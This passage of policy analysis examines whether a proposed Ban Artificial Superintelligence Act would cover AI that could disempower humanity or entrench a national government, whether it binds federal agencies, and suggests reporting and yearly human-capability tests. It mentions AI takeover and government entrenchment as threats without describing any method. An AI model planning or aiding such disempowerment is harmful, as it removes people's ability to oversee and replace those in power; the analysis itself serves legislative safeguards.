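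The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might cover the most extreme version of the case. If the government's AI could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, it would meet the bill's second definition even if it always obeyed orders. AI that could only keep one national government in power might not meet it. The sponsors' earlier summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment, which fits an attack on a government better than a government increasing its own power.

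It is also unclear whether the ban would bind the federal government. Reason describes it as applying to any "person", and American courts usually presume that the word excludes the federal government unless the law indicates otherwise. A clause naming federal agencies, the armed forces and intelligence services would remove the doubt.

Legislators could close part of the gap without defining tyranny. They could require a public report whenever an AI system takes over counting votes, choosing whom to prosecute or commanding armed police. They could also require a yearly test of whether people could still do the work without the system. Inspectors could check compliance with both requirements long before anyone knew whether a regime was permanent. But an entrenched government could repeal the law or keep the inspectors out, so legislators would have to pass the law while the opposition could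 still win an election.
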